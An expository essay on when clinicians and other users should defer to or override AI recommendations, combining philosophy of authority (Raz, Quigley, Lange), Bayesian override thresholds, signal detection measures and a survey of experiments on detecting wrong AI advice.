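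One difference is that nobody has to list the warning signs in advance. Quigley discusses a runner whose policy is to go out every day. Another philosopher had suggested that such a policy excludes discomfort, but not threats to health, as a reason to stay at home. Quigley replies that a sensible runner ignores a chilly morning but reconsiders in freezing hail, although both are only uncomfortable, so no category of reasons captures the distinction. That flexibility is useful to an individual, but a hospital would find it awkward. If it has a written list of five warning signs, it can train its staff to look for them and count how often each led to a correct override, which it can't easily do with whatever happens to strike each clinician as odd.

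The two views also differ on what the clinician may use after she has stopped. Preemption with a broader exception might let her consider the contradiction in the report, or a fact that the system lacked, but still bar her from acting on her own reading of the image. On Quigley's account, she may use anything once the habit breaks, including the faint line. He tries to show that any restriction would be bizarre with the example of an employee who has a policy of not considering whether to leave work early. Over lunch, the employee uses that day as an example in a conversation about the policy, and realises that he has nothing left to do and has not left early for months. If the policy excludes acting on these thoughts, he must stay at his desk, even though he has already done the thinking that the policy was meant to spare him.

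The example works because the policy existed to save effort, and the employee has already made that effort. A clinician also has reason to follow the system because it reads X-rays better than she does, and having already studied the image does not make her reading more accurate. If a misspelt name in the report makes her stop, reread the X-ray and override the system because of the faint line, she has let an unrelated error lead her to replace the system's judgment with her own, which is less reliable.

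Habits also dull attention. Quigley accepts that anyone who relies on an automatic process will miss some reasons that reflection would have revealed, and he describes a cycle in which good government gives people less cause to intervene and so makes their habit of obedience more stable. This is mostly welcome in a just state, but with a diagnostic system it means that the clinician may become less likely to notice a warning sign as the system gets better and the signs get rarer. Preemption can have this problem too, since a clinician who deliberately follows a rule of deference can also slip into following it without paying attention. Quigley warns that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched, but he gives no method for keeping it in balance.

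### Lange's four conditions for AI

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) takes up the same dispute for AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He argues that some of them are "artificial epistemic authorities", because within a particular domain they are much better placed than their users to find out what is true. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a belief. The case for this view is Raz's argument from the authority's better track record.

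Lange thinks that three standard objections to preemption apply with extra force to AI:

- Authorities are fallible and may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI system's reasoning is hard to inspect and its statistics are impressive, so users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- Preemption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. AI systems may shape what users see and believe, and they do not hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling human expert might.
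- A person who gives up her own reasons needs something in their place. A human expert can usually explain a diagnosis, but many AI systems return only a result, so a doctor who defers is left with a belief that she cannot support.

The second objection is weaker for a tool that reads wrist X-rays than for a system that filters someone's news. It also overstates the lack of warning signs, since a diagnostic system can attach a probability to each finding. But the user then needs to know how far to trust it.

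Lange proposes what he calls a total evidence view, in which users treat an output as a contributory reason and add it to their other evidence. In his detailed account, however, the user defers by default, and withholds her deference or reconsiders it if any of four conditions holds.

| Condition | What the user has to find out | Whether this reopens the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | Whether the question falls outside the domain for which someone has validated the system | No, if the makers have described that domain |
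| Undermined reliability | Whether the system shows a systematic bias or keeps making errors | Not in the present case, but someone has to establish the right answers in a sample of past cases |
| Conflicting authority | Whether a comparably reliable expert or AI system disagrees | No, but the disagreement does not show which of them is right |
| Novel evidence | Whether the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Partly, because she has to judge whether those reasons matter |

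The clinician can check for a domain mismatch by comparing the patient's age with the age range the system was tested on. To measure the system's reliability, the hospital needs an independent standard, such as later scans. If the clinician instead counts an error whenever the output differs from her own reading, a system that is better than she is and makes 10 errors in 100 will appear to make 26. To apply the condition on conflicting authorities, she needs a second opinion from someone about as reliable as the system. Her own disagreement doesn't qualify, because her record is worse.

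Novel evidence causes the most trouble. The clinician can often find out what information the system received. If it received only the image, it did not take into account how the patient reacted when the clinician pressed on the wrist. But if it received the entire medical record, including an old fracture that the clinician considers important, she may not be able to tell whether the system gave the fracture little weight for a good reason or missed it. Lange suggests that a user can give the system the additional reason and ask for an updated assessment. This is an easy check when the information is new. When the system already had it, a changed assessment is harder to interpret, because a chatbot may revise its answer merely in response to an objection.

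Lange claims that his view also gives a knowledge-based reason for human oversight, in addition to the moral reasons, and explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He thinks it protects professional skill too, because experts have to stay engaged to notice when a condition holds. This last claim is doubtful, because a clinician could compare ages, request second opinions and look up which data the system received without ever reading an X-ray, and her ability to read X-rays might still decline.

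### The preemptionist's answer

Lange names Constantin and Grundmann among the defenders of preemption for human experts. They base it on what they call source-sensitive defeat. A defeater is a consideration that takes away the force of another reason, and a source-sensitive defeater, as Lange describes it, concerns the credibility of the source of a person's evidence. This suggests a strong reply to Lange. When the clinician learns that the system reads images better than she does, she learns that her own reading comes from the less credible source, and she should stop relying on it. But this gives her no reason to discount the patient's age, the hospital's audit or the tenderness of the wrist.

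A preemptionist who argues this way can accept all four of Lange's conditions. A domain mismatch or a record of bias shows that the system is not an authority on the question. A conflict between two authorities leaves the user without a single judgment to adopt. Evidence that the system never received was not among the reasons its recommendation replaced. The preemptionist also doesn't have to regard the system as infallible, since the argument from track records requires only that it be better than the user. Where none of the conditions holds, both Lange and the preemptionist tell the user to defer.

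They still disagree about what to do with the clinician's own reading once new evidence has come in, and the arithmetic supports Lange. Suppose that, regardless of how she read the image, her examination of the wrist contradicts the system in three-quarters of the cases in which the system is wrong and in one-sixth of those in which it is right. In 1,000 patients, it will contradict the system on 75 of its 100 errors and on 150 of its 900 correct answers. If she considers only the output and the examination, she should follow the output even when the two conflict, because it is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. But in 90 of these 225 conflicts her own reading also contradicts the system, and the system is wrong in 60 of those 90. Overriding it in those 90 cases would raise the total from 900 correct answers to 930. Her reading is too weak to justify an override by itself, but she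 would lose those 30 extra correct answers by discarding it.

A preemptionist can fairly object that few clinicians have the figures the calculation needs. A clinician would need to know how often the examination misleads her, and that her errors are independent of the system's. She would also have to give her own reading no more weight than its record supports, but the case for deferring to the system arose from the worry that people trust their own judgment too much.

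## How likely an error must be before an override pays

Perry and Quigley both hold that a person should reach some level of confidence before she stops deferring, but neither works out what that level should be. If she wants the best results over many cases, the right level depends on how often the system is wrong, how much a warning sign raises the chance of an error, and how bad each kind of error is. The figures in the clinician example below are invented for illustration.

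### What a disagreement shows

Suppose the hospital replaces its diagnostic system with one that is right in 95% of cases. The clinician is still right in 80%, and her errors are independent of the system's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The system alone is right in 19% of cases (95% × 20%), and the clinician alone in 4% (5% × 80%). So they disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in 83% of those.

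Her disagreement raises the probability that the output is wrong from 5% to 17%, but an override would still be harmful about five times out of six.

The margin can be narrower with real systems. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People and AI systems disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly three out of five of those disagreements (21% of all cases, compared with 13% where the person was right). The AI systems were correct only 77% of the time on average. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a second person settles each disagreement.

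### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the odds of an error are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a warning sign is the share of wrong outputs that show it, divided by the share of right outputs that show it. Then:

odds of an error after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

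The clinician's own disagreement is a sign of this kind. Clinicians disagree in 80% of the cases where the system is wrong and 20% of those where it is right, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Disagreement therefore raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 17%, the same as before.

Doctors use the rule to interpret tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, a ratio of about 10. If an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises it to about 98%. If a 25-year-old has a 0.5% chance, the same result raises it only to about 5%.

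An accurate AI system is like the younger patient, because an error is unlikely before any warning sign appears. Suppose a warning sign, such as a report that contradicts itself, appears in 40% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 40. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if the clinician overrides whenever she sees the sign.

| | System right 95% of the time | System right 99% of the time |
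|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with the sign | 200 of 500 | 40 of 100 |
| Right outputs with the sign | 95 of 9,500 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Probability of an error, given the sign | 68% | 29% |
| Right answers if she always follows | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Right answers if she overrides on the sign | 9,605 | 9,841 |

Acting on the sign raises accuracy from 95% to 96.05% with the weaker system and lowers it from 99% to 98.4% with the stronger one. The sign is equally informative in both cases, but the stronger system makes only a fifth as many errors and gives slightly more right answers that could be wrongly overridden.

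An override improves accuracy only if the output is more likely wrong than right. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed the prior odds that the system was right, which are 19 to 1 for a system that is right 95% of the time and 99 to 1 for one that is right 99% of the time.

A sign can reach a ratio of 99 only if it is very rare in correct outputs, as the clearest mistakes are. Even a sign that appeared in every wrong output would have a ratio of only 100 if it also appeared in 1% of correct ones. A correct recommendation almost never contains a dose a hundred times the printed maximum, so such a dose justifies overriding even an excellent system. Correct recommendations sometimes exceed the maximum by a quarter, which is why the 50 mg dose was only suspicious.

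If signs are independent of each other among both right and wrong outputs, their ratios multiply. With the 99% system, neither the contradiction in the report nor the clinician's own reading justifies an override on its own. When both are present, the combined ratio is 160, and the probability of an error is 62%.

The clinician's reading counts for more when she is surer of it, provided that she is right as often as she expects to be. On that condition, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the rule that one should follow the AI whenever one's confidence is below its accuracy. The clinician would have to be more than 95% sure of her reading to override the system on confidence alone. This is more demanding than Raz's discount, which let her override whenever she still favored her view after some fixed adjustment.

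The system's accuracy can also vary from case to case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) identifies a level of stated AI confidence below which the person is more accurate than the AI. If the system reports 60% confidence in an image, and is right 60% of the time when it reports that level, the required ratio is 1.5. The clinician's ordinary disagreement, with its ratio of 4, is then enough to justify an override.

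### What each error costs

So far every error has counted the same. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, in which she follows a wrong output, and *H* the cost of a harmful override. If the output is wrong with probability *p*, following it costs *p* × *M* on average and overriding it costs (1 − *p*) × *H*. Overriding is cheaper when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

If a missed error and a harmful override are equally bad, the required probability of an error is one half. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the required probability falls to one eleventh, or about 9%. The required likelihood ratio falls by a factor of ten, from 19 to 1.9 for the weaker system and from 99 to 9.9 for the stronger. The contradictory report then justifies overriding either system. With the stronger system, acting on the report causes 99 harmful overrides in 10,000 cases but prevents 40 missed errors, which are as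 bad as 400 harmful overrides.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, they asked at what probability of disease a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. A doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

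*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold of this kind to donated kidneys. In the United States, kidneys are normally offered to patients in order of priority, and some deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Staff can offer a kidney out of order, but this bypasses people higher on the list. Pollack and colleagues treat keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence as twice as bad as an unnecessary bypass. Their system therefore favours leaving the sequence when there is more than a one-in-three chance that nobody will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

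The threshold for an override can depend on what the AI recommends, because one kind of error can do more harm than the other. If a missed fracture is ten times as bad as an unnecessary splint, the clinician should override "no fracture" when she thinks it is at least 9% likely to be wrong, but override "fracture" only when she thinks it is at least 91% likely to be wrong. She also needs a separate error rate for each kind of output. If the developers have tuned the system to avoid missing fractures, its "no fracture" reports will be wrong less often than its average error rate suggests.

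The calculation includes the size of a mistake as the harm it would cause. This avoids Raz's objection to using size as a test, because to use size this way the clinician needs to know only how harmful an error would be, not whether there is one. The clinician still needs the sign's likelihood ratio to judge which outputs are probably wrong. A sign that is equally common in right and wrong outputs has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability of an error at 5%, however harmful the error would be.

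Very high stakes can make the sign irrelevant. If a missed error did more than 19 times as much damage as a harmful override, the threshold for overriding would fall below 5%, and she would have to reject every such output from the weaker system without looking at it. The hospital would do better to stop acting on those outputs.

### The cost of looking

Someone has to find the warning signs, and that takes time. Suppose that reviewing an output costs *k*, and that the review leads the clinician to override a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, reviewing every output is worth its price when

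*e* × *h* × *M* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *H* > *k*

The first term is what she saves through corrective overrides, and the second is what she loses through harmful ones. If she rereads every image and overrides at each disagreement, *h* is 80% and *f* is 20%. With equal costs and the weaker system, she saves 4% of the cost of an error per case and loses 19%, so the review makes results worse even if it takes no time. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a harmful override, her net gain per case is 21% of the cost of a harmful override, and the review is worthwhile if it costs less than that, but with the stronger system she still loses more than she saves.

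Looking for the contradictory report is more worthwhile. With the weaker system and equal losses, it saves about 1% of the loss from an error per output. If an error takes 600 minutes to correct, the check is worth up to 6.3 minutes.

Even in the most favourable case, where a review finds every error and never rejects a right answer, it is worth doing only when the error rate exceeds *k* / *M*. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested a version of this rule with an AI model that reviewed financial briefs drafted by another. The instructions set a full check at 27 minutes and an escaped error at 600, so checking everything was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 10% and above, it always checked every line. The test used one model with these figures written into its instructions,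 so it is weak evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to them too. If a system has a 5% error rate, a perfect full check takes 27 minutes and prevents an average loss of 30. At 1%, it prevents an average loss of 6.

A reviewer can also stop checking partway. In Lijo's model, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Some checking is worthwhile if more than 0.85% of outputs are wrong (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that rate, the best policy is to check only until the share of undetected errors falls to 0.85%. A more accurate system therefore saves checking time but leaves as many errors in the finished work, until its own error rate is low enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

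A clinician can often investigate further before deciding whether to follow or override a recommendation. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how the availability of a test splits a doctor's single treatment threshold in two. Below the lower threshold she does nothing, above the upper one she treats at once, and in between she orders the test. Suppose the clinician can get a second check that objects to 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If wrongly following and wrongly overriding are equally harmful, the result can change her decision only if the probability of an error is already between about 5.3% and 90.5%. An ordinary output from the weaker system has a 5% chance of being wrong, just below that range, while one that contradicts itself has a 68% chance, well inside it. If she sends those 295 self-contradictory outputs for the second check,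 she ends up right in about 9,675 cases, 70 more than if she had overridden them all at once. Any expense, delay or harm from the check narrows the range from both ends.

To check only some outputs, reviewers need a sign of which ones are more likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, found that when a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of its outputs. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share they had to review to 49%.

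### Discrimination and response bias

Two clinicians may see the same warning signs and override at very different rates. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for this. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people tend to scowl harder, but someone who is concentrating may scowl too, so any cut-off will misclassify some people. The less the two groups overlap, the better an observer can tell them apart. Her cut-off determines which mistakes she makes more often, and the best cut-off depends on how common anger is and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

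Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who monitor AI, and Berger and colleagues use it to analyse how people take advice. They look at cases in which a person initially disagrees with the AI. The hit rate is how often she then follows right advice, and the false alarm rate is how often she follows wrong advice. Discrimination, written *d′*, and response bias, written *c*, are:

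*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means she follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means she tends to accept advice, and a positive *c* means she tends to reject it.

The next table applies these measures to the weaker system. In 10,000 cases, the clinician and the system disagree 2,300 times, and the system is right in 1,900 of these.

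| Clinician | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | *d′* | *c* | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | – | – | 9,500 |
| Inclined to accept | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 9,396 |
| Inclined to reject | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 8,886 |
| Best possible bias | 98% | 85% | 1 | −1.56 | 9,520 |
| Best possible bias, better discrimination | 96% | 41% | 2 | −0.78 | 9,664 |

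The clinicians in the second and third rows are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the more sceptical one gets 510 more cases wrong. Both do worse than someone who always follows the system. With the best possible bias, a *d′* of 1 adds only 20 right answers to the total, and the clinician has to follow the system in about 96% of disagreements to get them. Better discrimination offers a much larger gain, but telling staff to be more critical may change only their bias, which would make these results worse.

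Accuracy alone does not show which of the two has changed. People using differently designed systems can be equally accurate while requiring different amounts of evidence before they act (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026).

### Assumptions that can fail

The calculations assumed that the clinician's errors are independent of the system's, but hard cases are often hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. If the clinician and the weaker system were both wrong in 3% of cases instead of 1%, the system would be right in 89% of their disagreements instead of 83%, so her disagreement would be even weaker evidence that the system was wrong.

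Dependence also makes it wrong to multiply likelihood ratios. If the warning sign is a blurred image, for example, the blur may have misled the clinician too, so her reading adds less than a factor of 4. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for shared information. A second AI model may not supply independent evidence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

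The independence of a person's judgment is especially doubtful once they have seen the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its incorrect answers more often than not. A clinician who wants her reading to count as separate evidence should therefore record it before looking at the output.

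The calculations also treated the system's accuracy as known. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the same assumption but notes that in practice someone has to estimate the figures from cases people have verified. Lijo calculates that it takes about 67 audited outputs with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 4.5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

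The likelihood ratio of a warning sign is harder to estimate because it depends on a sample of errors, and a good system makes few. A thousand audited outputs from the 99% system would contain about ten errors, and perhaps four would show the sign. The true share of errors that show it could then plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Pollack and colleagues let their system decide only if the same action was best across the whole range of plausible values. In their test, it decided on 93.5% of kidneys and deferred the rest. If the other figures are exact, the clinician's sign has a likelihood ratio between 17 and 69. By the same rule, that is too low for an override when a missed error and a mistaken override are equally harmful (required ratio 99), and high enough when a missed error is ten times as harmful (9.9). If a missed error is three times as harmful, the required ratio is 33, which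 falls within the range, so the audit would not show whether to override.

Overestimating a system's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, including the time someone spends dealing with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses 7 minutes. Both figures assume that errors are frequent enough for each reviewer to do some checking.

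Finally, an override helps only if the replacement answer is right. Suppose the clinician's replacement is right 40% of the time on a question with several possible answers. When she acts on the contradictory report with the weaker system, she rejects 200 wrong outputs but corrects only 80 of them, and she replaces 95 right outputs with wrong answers. The required ratio rises from 19 to 47.5, so overriding on a sign with a ratio of 40 now introduces more errors than it corrects.

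The same problem reduces the value of a review. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who redoes the task whenever she detects an error, and it includes both the effort of redoing it and the chance that she gets it wrong. If redoing the task takes 10 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, then at an error rate of 5% the 27-minute full check prevents an average loss of 23.5 minutes instead of 30. The check therefore takes more time than it saves, even though it finds every error.

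## Experiments on whether people can tell right AI advice from wrong

The calculations so far used invented figures for how often the clinician catches the system's errors. Researchers can measure this by giving people AI advice on questions whose answers the researchers already know, then counting how often people override wrong advice and right advice. If each question has only two possible answers, the earlier rule for warning signs applies to these rates. For example, when the advice is right 75% of the time, people gain from overriding only if they are more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

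### Advice on used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, technical details and a price, and received recommendations from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers. The errors were the model's own, but the researchers selected the listings so that its advice was right in 75% of cases.

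Participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and about two-thirds of those they overrode were right. They were only 1.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation (39%) as a right one (28%). They were right in 64% of cases, but would have been right in 75% if they had followed every recommendation.

The researchers also tested whether a more informative display would help. The simplest version showed only the overall recommendation. Other versions added an explanation, a pair of separate assessments (one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details), or both.

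| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest version and 77.4% with the fullest, but their override rate for wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That fall might be due to chance, because the four versions did not differ detectably on wrong advice. Pooling the versions gives firmer evidence that the separate assessments lowered this rate, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations had no detectable effect on it. Accuracy was still five points higher with the fullest version than with the plainest, because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. In signal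 detection terms, the fuller display shifted participants' response bias toward following the advice but did little to improve their discrimination between right and wrong advice.

Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. When the photographs and the technical details led the model to the same conclusion, showing participants this agreement lowered their override rate for wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. But the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed, and both assessments came from the same model. When the assessments conflicted, showing the conflict had almost no effect. This doesn't prove that people ignore useful warnings, because the conflict carried no information about whether the advice was right. Participants also couldn't learn from their results, because nobody told them which answers were correct.

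Nothing in a listing established whether the price was fair, so participants could check the advice only by appraising the car themselves, which means going into the merits. Most of the errors were therefore probably unclear in Raz's sense, and his argument predicts that people will be poor at correcting such errors.

### Questions the AI found difficult

People might be more useful where the AI's confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with the 122 low-confidence questions mentioned earlier. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the questions ranged from reading comprehension to recognising deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. Participants, who came from an online pool of fact checkers, saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could search the internet.

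Participants adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. Of those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong, 22% still answered correctly because they could choose between two suggestions, so the 61% slightly overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer. People who rejected the AI's advice in these cases did only a little better, with 29% answering correctly. Overall, when the model was wrong, people rejected its advice and answered correctly in about 11% of cases, and rejected it and answered incorrectly in another 28%.

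Most people failed to correct the model because they did not know the answer either, and its advice was not the main cause of these failures. Of the questions the model got wrong, a group answering unaided got only 19% right, and the group that saw the model's suggestions got 25% right, a difference that could be due to chance. In a wider set of questions, the model was wrong on 31%, but the majority answer of unaided people was right on only 8.9% of the whole set when the model was wrong. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors.

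The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by proposing an answer that the participant could look for in a long text. On tedious questions, a wrong suggestion could hurt, because participants used it as a shortcut and skipped the careful work that would have exposed the error. Participants also tended to fix on the model's first suggestion and discount its second, even when the second was right.

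### Court filings with the evidence attached

Law students did much better at reviewing debt cases with an AI assistant that quoted its evidence. If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, an American court can rule against them by default, but it first has to check that the creditor's documents meet certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then had them review real cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned some of the students to use the assistant. Three trained annotators had reviewed each case separately, and the majority view counted as the right answer.

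For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked its evidence to the relevant page of the filing. For example, it might report that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022 and quote the sentence giving the date. A reviewer could open the page and compare the dates to see whether the creditor had sued within the four-year limit. This is a surface check, since the reviewer does not have to search some 55 pages again.

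Worledge and colleagues report that users caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and in about 93% on average over the seven requirements. Its users averaged about 94% and unassisted students about 88%. The users must therefore have corrected slightly more errors than they introduced. If they caught between half and all of the assistant's errors, the averages imply that they rejected between 3% and 7% of its right recommendations, which would make them about 15 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The one-point difference between the assistant and its users may be due to chance, but the ratio would still be about 13 if the two were equally accurate.

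The assistant misled some students. On the cases it got wrong, students who used it gave slightly fewer right answers than those who worked without it. Citations are also less useful when the assistant reports missing evidence, because there may be no passage to open. That may help explain why assisted students still rejected many sound filings. When they reported a defect in the date of the last payment, they were right only 57% of the time, though unassisted students did worse, at 41%.

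The experiment cannot show how much of this success was due to the citations, because the comparison group had no assistant. The students also had a checklist, legal training and more than twice the four minutes that court staff usually spend on a case. Experiments that directly vary the sources provide better evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people who used fallible AI systems to complete a task, and found that source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

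The same review found little benefit from general warnings. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much of its diagnostic advice they took. A warning attached to every output appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three domains. Users can rely on such descriptions to decide which outputs to examine.

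### Trivia players who answered first

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose what to submit. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

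Teams that started with the right answer switched to an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases, and teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a right one in 3.9%. By this measure under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but the 1.7% covers only cases in which the team started with the right answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or little confidence in theirs, and they then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so the teams probably followed a wrong answer in about a quarter of them. Under the used-car study's measure, all of those wrong choices would count as over-reliance.

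Some errors were easy to check. One question asked for the element midway between boron (element 5) and fluorine (element 9) in the periodic table, which is nitrogen (element 7). An agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The players had already said nitrogen and kept their answer.

Agreement misled the players much as it had misled the car buyers. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to an available right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer in more than 10% of cases. The confidence scores were little help. Teams that cited them as the reason for changing an answer were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for teams that cited their own knowledge.

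Over the tournament, the players did get better at choosing between agents that disagreed, with their rate of correct choices rising from 27.1% to 75.0%. Unlike the car buyers, they played for points and could see which agents had been right. Gor and colleagues also found that players tended to trust explanations that quoted the question or repeated its wording, but signs that an agent had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right. Explanations that used specific evidence from the question both persuaded players and tended to be right.

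### What expertise adds

A study of tutors gives reason to doubt that expertise explains why the law students and trivia players did better than the car buyers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether examples of praise for a student were effective. All of them first studied guidelines that recommend praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

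Wrong advice from GPT-4 misled both tutors and lay people, but it misled tutors less. On the examples that GPT-4 got wrong, tutors misjudged 51.6% without advice and about 70% with it, while lay people misjudged 53.6% without advice and about 80% with it. The figures with advice are averages over the four displays in the experiment.

The tutors' overall accuracy implies that they also overrode more of the correct recommendations, about 18% compared with about 11% for lay people. With AI advice, tutors were right 72% of the time and lay people 76%, both below GPT-4's 80%.

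The next table compares these results with those for the car buyers and law students. It includes some rates calculated from the published averages. The last column gives the ratio above which overriding improves accuracy.

| Study | Participants | Advice right | Override rate for wrong advice | Override rate for right advice | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Used-car buyers | 75% | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 3 |
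| Chen and colleagues | Tutors | 80% | 30% | 18% | 1.7 | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Lay people | 80% | 20% | 11% | 1.9 | 4 |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | 93% | Over 50% | 3–7% | About 15 | 13 |

The tutors were more sceptical than the lay people but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their training may not have helped with this task, since without AI they were right 70% of the time and lay people 71%. The study is therefore weak evidence about people whose expertise does make them more accurate. It does show that a hospital or school should not assume that professionals who are willing to override AI advice can tell when they should.

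The trivia tournament showed a similar pattern. Strong teams rejected too much right advice, weak teams accepted too much wrong advice, and teams of middling ability balanced the two errors best. In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often, but this alone doesn't show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, because the tutors also overrode wrong advice more often.

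The law students stand out mainly because they could check a recommendation against a document and a written rule, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their results. The fact checkers could search the internet and still failed to correct most of the model's errors, so access to information was not enough by itself. A source seems to help most when it leads directly to a fact that would confirm or refute the answer.

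### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Accurate medical AI systems make few errors, so researchers sometimes plant them. In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations, some of which the researchers had systematically biased. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, the biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. The clinicians did not recognise enough of the errors to avoid being misled. Because the bias was systematic, someone comparing cases might have found a pattern in the errors, even if no single recommendation looked wrong.

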